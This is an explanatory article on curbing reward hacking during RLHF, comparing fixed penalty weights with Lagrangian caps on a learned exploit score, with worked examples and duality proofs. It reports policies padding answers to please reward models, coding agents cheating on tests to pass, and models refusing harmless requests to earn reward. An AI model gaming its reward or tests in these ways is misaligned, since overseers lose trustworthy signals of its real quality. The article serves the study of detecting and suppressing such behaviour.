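# Penalising or capping learned exploit features when optimising against a reward model

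## The exploit score and the two ways to suppress it

Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Open-ended writing has no formula for the right score, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to supply one. Annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer a number so that the gap between the two numbers predicts the annotators' choice. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual form, in which an answer that scores one point above the other should win about 73% of comparisons. The developer then freezes the reward model and optimises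 the language model against it. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, because it is in effect a rule that gives every possible answer a probability.

The reward model's score, which the literature calls the proxy reward, stands in for a better measure of quality, called the gold reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses "reward hacking" for cases where a model gets high reward by exploiting flaws in how the developer specified the reward, without doing what the developer intended. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes the tell-tale sign as a proxy reward that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality falls. However, an exploit can also raise the proxy reward and leave quality flat.

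Length is the standard example. People comparing two answers often prefer the longer one, often with good reason, because it covers another case or explains a step that the shorter one skipped. A reward model trained on those choices picks up the correlation and then rewards padding as much as explanation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) ranks the exploitation of writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. Policies learn to write more because longer answers reliably score higher, whether or not they are more accurate. This is awkward to fix because features such as length are partly informative about quality, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) stresses. Removing length from the reward altogether would discard some real signal.

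The usual brake on all this is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The developer keeps a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charges the policy for moving its outputs away from it:

maximise E[reward] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers to them, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference policy. The exact solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring answer becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other when β = 0.5, but only about 1.65 times as likely when β = 2.

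A KL penalty therefore limits how strongly the policy can optimise against the reward model. The penalty doesn't depend on why an answer scores well, so it is the same for a shift towards padding as for an equally large shift towards accuracy. Wahi illustrates this with a calculation over five possible outputs. The starting model already produces one of them half the time, and that output has a true reward of 0 but a proxy reward of 0.90. Optimising the proxy lowers the true reward from the outset, and even a small shift from the starting model does damage because the bad output was already common.

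### Splitting the reward

A developer who can score the exploit itself can use more targeted remedies. An exploit feature is a learned feature that raises the reward without reflecting better quality, and a response's exploit score measures how strongly the response relies on such features. The clean reward is what remains of the reward after their contribution is removed.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) split a reward into contributions from features inside a single reconstructed reward model. They mark some features as suspect, then add up the suspect and remaining contributions separately. The suspect total is the exploit score. It has the same units as the reward, and the two totals add up to the full reward.

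In other work the exploit score comes from outside the reward model. It can be a simple count, as in Lamparth and colleagues, who subtract a multiple of the number of tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes). It can also come from a detector, meaning any classifier, probe or judge model that produces an exploit score or a flag. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector that scores, from 0 to 1, how much a coding agent's work looks like cheating on its tests. In both set-ups the developer subtracts the exploit score from the full proxy and never computes a clean reward.

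The effect of a penalty weight depends on whether we subtract the penalty from the full reward or the clean reward. Suppose a concise answer has a clean reward of 2.0 and earns another 0.2 for its length, while a padded version has a clean reward of 1.8 and earns another 1.0 for its length. The reward model gives them 2.2 and 2.8, so training moves towards padding. The concise answer already scores higher on the clean reward, without any penalty. But if we subtract half the exploit score from the full reward, the totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the padded answer still scores higher. The concise answer scores higher only when the weight exceeds 0.75, and a weight of 1 just cancels the exploit's contribution.

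### A fixed weight or a cap

The penalised objective puts a price on the exploit:

maximise E[clean reward] − η · E[exploit score]

The penalty weight η is a constant chosen before training. At η = 0.5, the two answers above score 1.9 and 1.3, so the padded one trails by 0.6, compared with 0.2 on the clean reward alone.

The capped objective states a result instead of a price:

maximise E[clean reward] subject to E[exploit score] ≤ ε

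The KL penalty normally stays in place under either. Gradient-based training has no direct way to obey a "subject to", so the usual approach, the Lagrangian method, turns the cap back into a penalty with a weight that moves. The policy trains on the clean reward minus λ times the exploit score, and at intervals the algorithm resets the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + step · (E[exploit score] − ε))

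The "step" is the dual step-size. Take a cap of 0.2, a step of 0.5 and a multiplier that starts at 0.

- In the first batch the responses average an exploit score of 1.0, which is 0.8 over the cap. λ becomes 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
- The policy, now paying 0.4 per unit, pads less and averages 0.6. That is still 0.4 over, and λ becomes 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.
- At that price the average drops to 0.1, below the cap by 0.1. λ eases to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

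If the average stayed at 0.1, λ would keep falling by 0.05 per update until it reached zero, where the max stops it from falling further. More likely, padding would increase again as the penalty weakened, and λ would rise in response. Beigi and colleagues aptly compare the mechanism to a thermostat, which also responds with a lag. After the third update, the policy meets the cap but is still penalised at nearly the full rate.

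Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that setting the dual step-size to zero gives a fixed penalty, because the multiplier then never leaves its starting value. Outside convex problems, the penalised and capped objectives need not lead to the same policy, so the cap is not always just an automatic way to find a good η.

### Three things that "hard constraint" can mean

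Beigi and colleagues cap an average and call this a "hard constraint", a phrase that also covers two much stricter arrangements.

In most published work, a cap is a limit on the average, enforced by a multiplier. In language-model training, this approach builds on Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2023), which uses one model for helpfulness and another for the cost of harmful content. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the objective as maximising the reward, less a KL penalty, subject to an average cost of at most τ. A policy can meet this constraint even when some of its responses far exceed the limit. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts and a rule that any cost above zero is unsafe. One response has a cost of −10 and the other +5, so the average is −2.5 and the policy passes, although half of its responses are unsafe. They also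 trained a model that already met the average constraint while nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and optimising under that constraint did not make it any safer.

An exploit score that cannot go below zero limits this, because no response can offset another's positive score with a negative one. With a cap of 0.2 on the average score, at most one answer in five can score 1.0 or higher, but those answers can still be as padded as before.

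The second meaning is that the exploit score must not exceed ε for any prompt and any answer the policy might give. A reader would naturally take "hard" to mean this, but it is much more difficult to train for. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that neural-network training handles a requirement on every possible response poorly, so many earlier works relax it to a limit on expected cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also limits only the average, arguing that focusing on the worst response makes optimisation brittle, so "certifiable" in its title does not mean that every response is guaranteed to stay within the limit.

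Peng and colleagues penalise only the excess, max(0, cost), so that a very safe answer cannot offset an unsafe one. The average excess is zero only if no response goes over the limit, though they claim better safety only on nearly all prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tightens Safe RLHF in a different way, to address its lack of a formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint at all.

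The third meaning is removal, in which the developer discards offending responses so that training never reinforces them. Wong and colleagues call this screening. They drop every response that the detector flags and train on the rest. Beigi and colleagues do this without reinforcement learning. They sample several answers to a prompt, pick the best by a reward that already penalises the exploit, and use that answer for fine-tuning only if its exploit score is below a limit. Wahi classes such filters as hard constraints, along with access controls such as keeping an agent away from cached answers it could copy.

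A filter applies to every response that enters training, but it removes only what the detector catches and does not constrain what the finished model writes. In the coding runs that Wong and colleagues screened with a probe, the policy still learned to hack from responses that the probe had misjudged from the start.

### What a person still chooses

As Beigi and colleagues write, the cap's adaptive mechanism removes the need to tune the penalty's η by hand, but a person must instead choose the dual step-size, the starting multiplier and ε.

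Still, the three are not equally troublesome. The starting multiplier is usually zero. Any other value is a hand-picked penalty weight, but later updates can correct it. Ramirez and colleagues argue that the dual step-size is an ordinary tuning matter because it affects how well training solves the problem, whereas a wrong η makes training solve the wrong problem. They concede that the multiplier may oscillate and need damping, which adds more settings.

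The main decision in capping an exploit score is the value of ε. Because ε is in the same units as the score, anyone can check afterwards whether the policy met it, but it is hard to choose well. Beigi and colleagues typically set it at 10–20% of the policy's exploit score before the repair, regardless of how much of that score came from useful behaviour. Many exploit scores seem to have no clear threshold. For length, for example, nobody knows the right average amount of padding-like text. Ramirez and colleagues, who otherwise favour constraints, accept that a penalty suits a quantity that one wants to discourage but that has no clear threshold.

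Both methods also depend on how the detector is designed. Wong and colleagues set their probe's threshold so that about 5% of innocent responses in a validation set would exceed it. They also had to decide whether the reward penalty should be proportional to the score or fixed for every response over the threshold. Beigi and colleagues mark a feature as suspect when its contribution on known hacked examples is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. Adjusting η or ε cannot correct a mistake in the detector, because training responds only to the detector's score.

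### Too little and too much

Under-suppression means that the exploit still increases reward after the intervention, so the policy keeps using it. Jiang and colleagues trained a coding agent with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 for failing, minus a weight times the detector's score. With no penalty, 81.6% of the passing solutions cheated, and with a weight of 0.5, 81.3% did. This is mostly because a cheat that the detector catches with full confidence still receives 0.5, while an honest attempt that fails receives nothing. The share of passing solutions that cheated fell to 29.8% at a weight of 1, and to between roughly 1% and 5% at weights of 2 and 10. A cap can also under-suppress the exploit if ε is too loose, or if the multiplier rises so slowly that training ends before the exploit stops increasing reward.

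Over-suppression occurs when an intervention also suppresses legitimate behaviour that shares the penalised feature. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per hundred tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but it also lowered accuracy on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy held steady on a multiple-choice test, where a long answer gains nothing. Without the penalty, accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the drop, not reinforcement learning itself.

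It is less certain how much of that harm came from losing useful length. The penalised model also began using more confident wording, and Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result mainly as one bias replacing another. They use "overcorrection" only for cases where true quality falls and no other bias shifts.

Refusals show the danger more clearly. A model that has learned to earn reward by refusing harmless requests uses much the same phrases when it refuses dangerous ones, so a heavy penalty on those phrases could reduce both kinds of refusal. Beigi and colleagues therefore report the refusal rate for benign prompts, which should fall, separately from the rate for harmful prompts, which should not. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds a safeguard earlier, when a language model proposes new flaws to penalise. That model is instructed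 to return an empty list rather than penalise genuine quality.

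## When a penalty weight and a cap give the same policy

Suppose the developer keeps the KL penalty and can assign any probabilities to the model's possible answers. Then every penalty weight produces the same policy as some cap. Conversely, every binding cap that some policy can stay strictly below produces the same policy as exactly one weight. A cap binds if training on the clean reward alone would exceed it. The proof also shows how to calculate the weight for a given cap.

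### The policy for a given weight

Take one prompt and a weight λ. The derivation is the same whether a person picked the weight or a multiplier settled on it, so λ stands for both here. Let u(y) be the net reward of answer y, meaning its clean reward minus λ times its exploit score. The developer wants the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) · [u(y) − β · log(π(y) / ref(y))]

where ref(y) is the reference model's probability for y and the sum runs over all possible answers. Now consider one particular policy:

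π_λ(y) = ref(y) · exp(u(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of ref(y) · exp(u(y)/β) over all answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives u(y) = β · log(π_λ(y)/ref(y)) + β · log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. So π_λ is the single best policy, with an objective value of β · log Z. This is the KL-penalised solution from the previous section, with the net reward in place of the reward.

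A small example makes the formula concrete. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Clean reward | Exploit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, concise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B, long and useful | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C, padded | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

With a penalty weight of 1, the net rewards are 1.0, 1.0 and −1.5. Multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of its net reward gives 1.359, 0.815 and 0.045, which add up to 2.219. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 61.2%, 36.7% and 2.0%. The average exploit score is 0.367 × 0.5 + 0.020 × 2.0, or 0.224.

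The same calculation for other training rewards gives:

| Training reward | A | B | C | Average exploit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reward plus exploit score | 22.6% | 36.9% | 40.5% | 0.995 |
| Clean reward alone | 44.8% | 44.3% | 10.9% | 0.439 |
| Clean reward, η = 1 | 61.2% | 36.7% | 2.0% | 0.224 |
| Clean reward, cap of 0.199 (λ ≈ 1.23) | 64.2% | 34.4% | 1.3% | 0.199 |
| Clean reward, η = 5 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0.001% | 0.038 |

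Removing the exploit's contribution from the reward cuts the exploit score by more than half, even without an exploit penalty. The padded answer still appears 10.9% of the time because the reference model already produced it often and the KL penalty discourages large changes from that model.

A weight of 5 over-suppresses the penalised feature. A weight of 1 already reduces the padded answer's probability to 2%, so raising the weight further mostly lowers the probability of B, which shares some of that feature. B drops from 36.7% to 7.5%, even though it has the highest clean reward of the three answers.

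### From a cap to a weight

If the policy π_λ maximises the penalised objective with weight λ and has an average exploit score of s, it is also the best policy under a cap of s. Any policy that scored no higher than s on the exploit and did better on clean reward minus the KL penalty would also do better on the penalised objective. No such policy exists, because π_λ already maximises that objective. The policy for η = 1 is therefore also the best policy under a cap of 0.224.

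To go from a cap to a weight, we need the dual function. For a cap ε, it gives the highest value that any policy can reach when exceeding the cap costs λ per unit and staying below it earns λ per unit:

g(λ) = max over π of { E[clean reward] − β · KL − λ · (E[exploit score] − ε) }

The closed form turns this into an explicit formula, with the average taken over prompts:

g(λ) = β · E[log Z] + λε

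A policy that meets the cap never loses anything from the extra term, so g(λ) is never below the best result that the capped problem allows. The aim is to find the λ at which the two are equal. Differentiating gives the slope and the curvature:

g′(λ) = ε − E[exploit score under π_λ]

g″(λ) = E[variance of the exploit score among answers to a prompt] / β

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, prove these formulas for a developer who has only a fixed set of human comparisons. Their constraint is a minimum on a second reward, so getting the version above requires flipping the signs of the exploit score and the cap. They write η for the KL weight, which is β here. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* derives the same result directly for a cap on cost.

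The slope of g is the cap minus the average exploit score, so the usual multiplier update works by using this difference to move λ against the slope. The curvature is positive as long as some prompt has answers with different exploit scores. The average exploit score therefore always falls as λ rises, so it takes each value only once.

In the example, the average is 0.439 at λ = 0 and approaches zero as λ grows. At the top of Beigi and colleagues' usual range, the cap would be 20% of 0.995, or 0.199. The average falls to that value at λ ≈ 1.23. Because the average then equals the cap, the extra term in g is zero and the policy achieves the value of g. No policy within the cap can do better than g, so this policy solves the capped problem.

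A cap above 0.439 does not change the policy, and its multiplier is zero. No finite penalty weight matches a cap of exactly zero. That cap would require the model to give answer A every time, but with any finite weight the closed form gives B and C some probability. The theorems exclude this case by assuming Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to fall strictly below the cap.

The curvature also shows how quickly increasing the penalty weight becomes less effective. In the example, the average exploit score falls at a rate of 0.353 per unit of weight at λ = 0, 0.122 at λ = 1 and 0.017 at λ = 5. Most of the variance comes from the padded answer, so a heavier penalty has little further effect once that answer is rare. Because the variance is divided by β, a stronger KL penalty also weakens the effect of the exploit penalty. At λ = 1, the average exploit score is 0.309 with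 β = 2, compared with 0.224 with β = 1.

Because the average only falls as the weight rises, a developer can find the right weight by repeatedly halving an interval. Latham and Moharrami give an upper limit for that interval, based on any policy known to stay strictly below the cap. Always giving answer A is such a policy here, and their formula gives an upper limit of about 4.0 for λ.

The search doesn't require training a model at each step, because the formula for g involves only the reference model's answers and their scores. The developer can sample and score those answers once, then test as many weights as needed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, do this first and then train a single model with the resulting weight held fixed. Without the closed form, testing each weight can require a full training run.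 In an example Ramirez and colleagues give from a different problem, where a neural network had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero, finding a suitable penalty weight by halving took seven such runs.

These weights are for a penalty subtracted from the clean reward. If the penalty were subtracted from the full proxy instead, the cap of 0.199 would correspond to a weight of about 2.23, because the first unit of weight only cancels the exploit's contribution to the proxy.

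### The multiplier as a price

Economists call the multiplier λ at the solution the shadow price of the cap. If ε falls by a small amount, the best achievable value of clean reward minus the KL penalty falls by about λ times that amount.

In the example, the best value is 1.110 without a cap and 0.993 with a cap of 0.199. Tightening the cap to 0.189 lowers the value by about another 0.013. The multiplier also rises from 1.23 to 1.33, so the next reduction of the same size would lower the value by more. At η = 5 the value is only 0.573. A cap of 0.038 would give the same policy and the same value, so a cap does not prevent over-suppression if it is too tight.

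A cap that doesn't bind has an equivalent penalty weight of zero. A high equivalent weight may indicate that the cap is suppressing good answers, but it is hard to interpret alone because it also depends on the scale of the rewards.

### What stays fixed when the scores change

Suppose the developer switches to a reward model that doubles the three answers' clean rewards to 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0, while the exploit scores and β stay the same. With η = 1, the average exploit score rises from 0.224 to 0.266. Under the cap, the multiplier rises from about 1.23 to about 1.87 and the average stays at 0.199.

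With the weight fixed at η = 1, the average rises because the useful long answer goes from 36.7% to 49.2%, while the padded answer falls from 2.0% to 1.0%. Under the cap, the useful long answer reaches only 38.9%. The cap keeps the average within the limit the developer chose, but whether that is an improvement depends on how well the exploit score separates padding from useful length.

The multiplier doesn't quite double because β stayed the same, so the larger rewards also move the policy further from the reference model. If β doubles along with the clean rewards, the multiplier doubles exactly, to about 2.45, and the capped policy doesn't change. A fixed weight of 1 then has half its former effect, and the average exploit score rises to 0.303. Ramirez and colleagues describe this problem when they write that penalty coefficients rarely transfer between tasks. A coefficient's effect depends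 on the scale of the objective and of the constrained quantity, whereas the cap needed no adjustment here.

However, the penalty weight has the advantage if the units of the exploit score change. When the exploit score comes from features inside the reward model, as in Beigi and colleagues' work, doubling the whole reward also doubles the exploit score. If β doubles too, η = 1 gives the same policy as before, but a cap left at 0.199 becomes twice as strict. Its multiplier rises to about 2.8, and the useful long answer falls to about 20%. Setting the cap as a percentage of the original exploit score avoids this, provided the developer measures that score again after the change.

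The effect of a cap also depends on where the exploit score has its zero. Latham and Moharrami note that a score learned from pairwise comparisons has no natural zero, since adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged. This shift doesn't change the policy under a fixed penalty, because it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, but it changes the average that the developer compares with the cap. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by constraining the improvement over the reference model's average, so the shift cancels out.

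Both methods can reach the same policies in this setting. When rewards change, however, a fixed weight keeps the exchange rate between clean reward and exploit score constant, while a cap keeps the average exploit score constant.

### How far the result applies to trained models

The exact match assumes that the developer can choose any policy, knows the exploit score of every answer, and finds the exact optimum. None of these assumptions fully holds for a real language model. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that the problem has the required structure when optimising over probabilities, but not over a network's parameters. Errors in the score and oscillating multipliers can also make the two methods give different policies in practice. The sum in Z is impractical to compute for open-ended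 text, so the developer has to estimate it from samples.

Huang and colleagues ran the best available test of whether the formula is still useful. They sampled 128 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model for each of 1,000 prompts and scored the answers for helpfulness and safety. They used only those samples to predict how much the average safety score would change at eight weights, then trained a model at each weight and measured the change.

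Six of the eight predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval for the trained model. The other two were too low by 0.04 and 0.14 points, which are small errors for predictions that ranged from −1.42 to 5.39. Increasing the weight had diminishing returns, as the curvature implies. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.75 added 4.24 points to the predicted safety score, but raising it from 1.25 to 2.0 added only 0.85.

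This is good evidence that ordinary training can get close to the closed form, at least for one model and one constraint. It doesn't show that the safety score was right, because the same model produced the scores for both training and evaluation.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* tests the link between cap and weight without training the policy further. The method samples several answers from a model and keeps the one that maximises helpfulness score minus λ times harmfulness score. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the calculated weight λ was 0.6. With smaller weights, average harm exceeded the limit, while larger weights met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

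Results were less clear in a second evaluation, where GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the answers barely changed between weights of 0, 0.6 and 2.0. The paper attributes this to the judge treating helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly the same thing, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models. That is plausible, but it means the clearest support for the calculated weight comes from learned scoring models like those the method optimises.

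Runs that adjust the multiplier during training also behave as expected. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, the multiplier rose while the model's cost was above the limit, then fell once the cost dropped below it. Looser limits produced models that were more helpful but less harmless.

Latham and Moharrami's own experiment is a narrower check that uses PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people compared pairs of answers for safety and for helpfulness. It has about 74,000 training examples and 7,000 test examples. They learned a score for each quality and looked for the policy with the best safety score subject to a minimum average helpfulness score. They set that minimum 70% of the way from the reference policy's average to the highest average possible.

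The reference policy fell short of the minimum by 0.2394. After 1,000 updates of the multiplier, the shortfall was 0.0006 on the training data and zero on the test data. The average safety score on the training data also improved, from −1.90 to −1.60.

The policy in this experiment only chose between two existing answers to each prompt, so it could apply the closed form directly, and no language model was trained. The step-size rule was a heuristic that the paper's theorems do not cover. The result confirms that a multiplier search can find the weight for a given constraint on real preference data, but Huang and colleagues' trained models are better evidence of whether a language model will follow the formula.

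## Where a fixed weight and a cap come apart

The match between weights and caps in the previous section relied on a KL penalty and on the developer being able to give any answer any probability. Developers can't do this when they train a neural network. Ramirez and colleagues argue that in that case a fixed weight is often the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement, such as a memory budget or a limit on unsafe responses.

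A fixed weight may not be an adequate substitute for a cap, for three reasons. There may be no weight whose best solution is also the best solution within the cap. If one exists, finding it can take many training runs. And a weight doesn't set a level that the model must meet, so someone can relax the requirement by lowering the weight, which looks like routine tuning.

### A problem that no weight solves

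To prove the first point, they choose a number x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x, subject to the cap sin x ≤ ε. We can read x as how heavily a policy relies on an exploit, cos x as the loss, and sin x as the exploit score. As x increases, the loss falls from 1 to 0 and the exploit score rises from 0 to 1, so the best x within the cap is the one where the exploit score equals ε. With a cap of 0.5, that is x = 0.524, where the loss is 0.866.

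With a fixed weight c, the problem becomes minimising cos x + c · sin x. The sum's second derivative is negative between the two ends of the range, so its minimum is at one end. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2.

- If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2. The exploit score is 1, which violates the cap.
- If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0. The exploit disappears, but the loss is as high as it can be.
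- If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie.

No weight gives 0.524. The Lagrange multiplier at that point is 0.577, but using 0.577 as a fixed weight sends x to π/2.

The same thing can happen in any problem where the plot of the lowest available loss at each exploit score bulges upward. A weighted sum can reach only the points on this plot that a straight line can touch from below. In this example the plot is a quarter circle that bulges upward, so only its ends are reachable. A developer can't easily check for a bulge in advance, since that would mean solving the capped problem first.

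### Two tests of how hard a weight is to tune

The sparsity search mentioned earlier took seven runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits with at most 50% of its parameters active. A penalty weight of 0.001 left 84.5% active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. After five more runs they reached a weight of 0.221, which left 50.5% active, within their tolerance of one percentage point.

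This shows that hitting a limit exactly takes a lot of tuning, but not that staying within it does, since a weight of 1 already met the limit in one of the first two runs. Ramirez and colleagues say that run lost performance by overshooting, yet its training accuracy was 99.97%, and all seven runs scored between 99.96% and 100%.

Overshooting did much more harm in their second test. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points, half from each class, and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as penalty weights and then as dual step sizes.

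| Setting | Average probability | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50.0% | 99.75% |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| Fixed weight of 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| Fixed weight of 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.25% |
| Adaptive multiplier, 15 of 20 step-sizes | 70.0% | 84.25% |

None of the 20 fixed weights came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step-sizes did. The other five step-sizes were too small for the multiplier to grow in time, including one of zero, which left the multiplier unchanged. Even the weight that came closest to the target gave accuracy about ten points lower than the adaptive runs.

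Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well find a fixed weight that works. Each non-zero value on the grid is about 2.15 times the one before, and the multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of them. They found that a wide range of step-sizes leads to the target, whereas a weight has to be nearly right. The adaptive runs also took only about 5% longer than the penalised ones, and under 2% longer in the sparsity problem.

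### When the threshold has no meaning

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty suits a quantity with no clear threshold, and many exploit scores have none. A developer who follows Beigi and colleagues in capping the score at 10–20% of its original value could justify 5% or 30% just as easily. Meeting such a cap exactly has little value in itself, which weakens the argument from the two tests.

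The argument is stronger for conduct that a developer wants to rule out, such as a coding agent altering its tests, because the natural limit is then zero. However, under a KL penalty, no finite weight matches a cap of exactly zero, and an imperfect detector's output may never reach zero.

Ramirez and colleagues also accept that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough. They acknowledge that a constraint met on training data may be violated on new data, but reply that penalties have the same problem.

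### Randomised policies close the gap

The cosine example requires a single choice of x, but a language model assigns probabilities to many answers. If the example also allows mixing, choosing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half gives an average exploit score of 0.5 and an average loss of 0.5. This meets the cap, and the loss is lower than the 0.866 of the best single choice. Changing the proportions reaches every other point on the straight line between the two ends, so the bulge no longer matters.

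Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds generally. The duality gap is the difference between the best value the capped problem allows and the minimum of the dual function from the previous section. They show that the gap is zero over all stochastic policies if the rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint by a positive margin.

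The proof describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. Any weighted average of two policies' frequencies is achieved by some third policy. Its reward and constraint values are the same weighted average of the two policies' values, so the curve of best achievable reward against constraint level is concave and has no points that a weighted sum would miss.

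A zero gap means that the best values match, but it doesn't guarantee that a fixed weight will produce the right policy. In the cosine example, a weight of 1 makes the half-and-half mixture optimal, but also every other mixture of the two ends. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same difficulty in a monitoring task. An agent moves between a base and two regions, and must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the task.

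Now suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 per step at the base and a fixed reward per step in each region. If either region's reward is above 1, the agent does best by staying in the region with the higher reward. If both are below 1, it does best by returning to the base every other step, which leaves too little time for the two regions. The required policy is optimal only when both regions' rewards equal 1, and then every policy earns the same.

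With an adaptive multiplier, several policies can still tie for best. The multiplier switches the agent between them, so that their average over time meets the requirements even if no single policy does. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multipliers after training and feed them to the policy as an extra input. This would be an unusual way to deploy a language model. In the idealised setting it is unnecessary, because the KL penalty leaves exactly one best policy for each weight.

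The zero-gap result also depends on knowing how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a worked example in which a policy must do well under the worst of several possible environments. The gap is positive in that example, but zero without the uncertainty.

Neural networks also bring back a gap. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the network's error in approximating the policies it would need. They also trained an agent to reach a goal across one of two bridges while avoiding the unsafe one with 99% probability. When they solved for the best policy exactly at each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. With a single training step per multiplier update, it shrank more slowly, and the theory guarantees only that it ends near zero.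 Forcing the agent to treat groups of neighbouring positions alike widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent failed to learn the task.

They concede that most networks in this literature output only the mean and sometimes the variance of an action, so they can't represent every policy. This objection applies less to language models, which output a probability for every possible next token, but the limits of finite training still apply.

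### Why the multiplier oscillates

A multiplier is a running total of past gaps between the exploit score and the cap. It rises while the score is above the cap, so it peaks just as the score gets back to the cap. The penalty is then heaviest when the policy needs no further correction, and the score keeps falling. The multiplier starts to drop, but it may stay too high for some time. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes this as dual lag, with violations while the multiplier is small and excessive caution once it has grown.

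Li and colleagues explain the mechanism with a problem in which one set of variables moves to raise a product and another moves to lower it. With one variable on each side, x and y, and a step-size α, the updates are:

x ← x + α · y  
y ← y − α · x

The solution is x = y = 0. If x and y are updated simultaneously, each step rotates the point (x, y) around the solution and multiplies its distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the point is about 64% further away after 100 steps. The term λ · (exploit score − cap) is the same kind of product.

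Averaging over all the steps can cancel out the rotation, and most guarantees for standard multiplier methods concern such averages. But developers deploy the final model, which may come from any point in the cycle. A KL penalty helps by adding curvature in the policy, but the objective is still linear in the multiplier, so the usual guarantees for the last step don't apply.

Li and colleagues' smallest example has two answers and a cap of 0.3 on the probability of the higher-reward one. The reference model gives that answer a probability of exactly 0.3, so the reference model is the best policy. The standard updates still failed to converge with step sizes of 0.6.

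The simplest remedy is a smaller dual step-size, but the multiplier may then never reach the value needed to enforce the cap. Damping is usually better, and a proportional–integral (PI) controller provides it by adding a multiple of the current gap to the running total of past gaps. Part of the penalty then weakens as soon as the gap narrows. This method is also known as the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty for missing the cap to the usual multiplier term.

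The cosine example shows why the squared penalty can be necessary. With a cap of 0.5 and the correct multiplier of 0.577, the right answer is x = 0.524, but the function that training minimises has its maximum there, so gradient descent moves away from it. Adding (ρ/2) · (sin x − 0.5)² makes that point a local minimum once ρ exceeds about 1.54. Ramirez and colleagues found that a PI controller with heavy damping reached the right answer at all eight caps they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. Without damping, x either oscillated or got stuck at one end.

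Optimistic updates replace the latest gap with a forecast of the next one, which is twice the latest gap minus the previous gap. In the three-batch example near the start, the average exploit score was 0.8 above the cap in the first batch and 0.4 above it in the second. The standard rule raised the multiplier from 0.4 to 0.6 after the second batch. An optimistic rule would leave it at 0.4, because 2 × 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.

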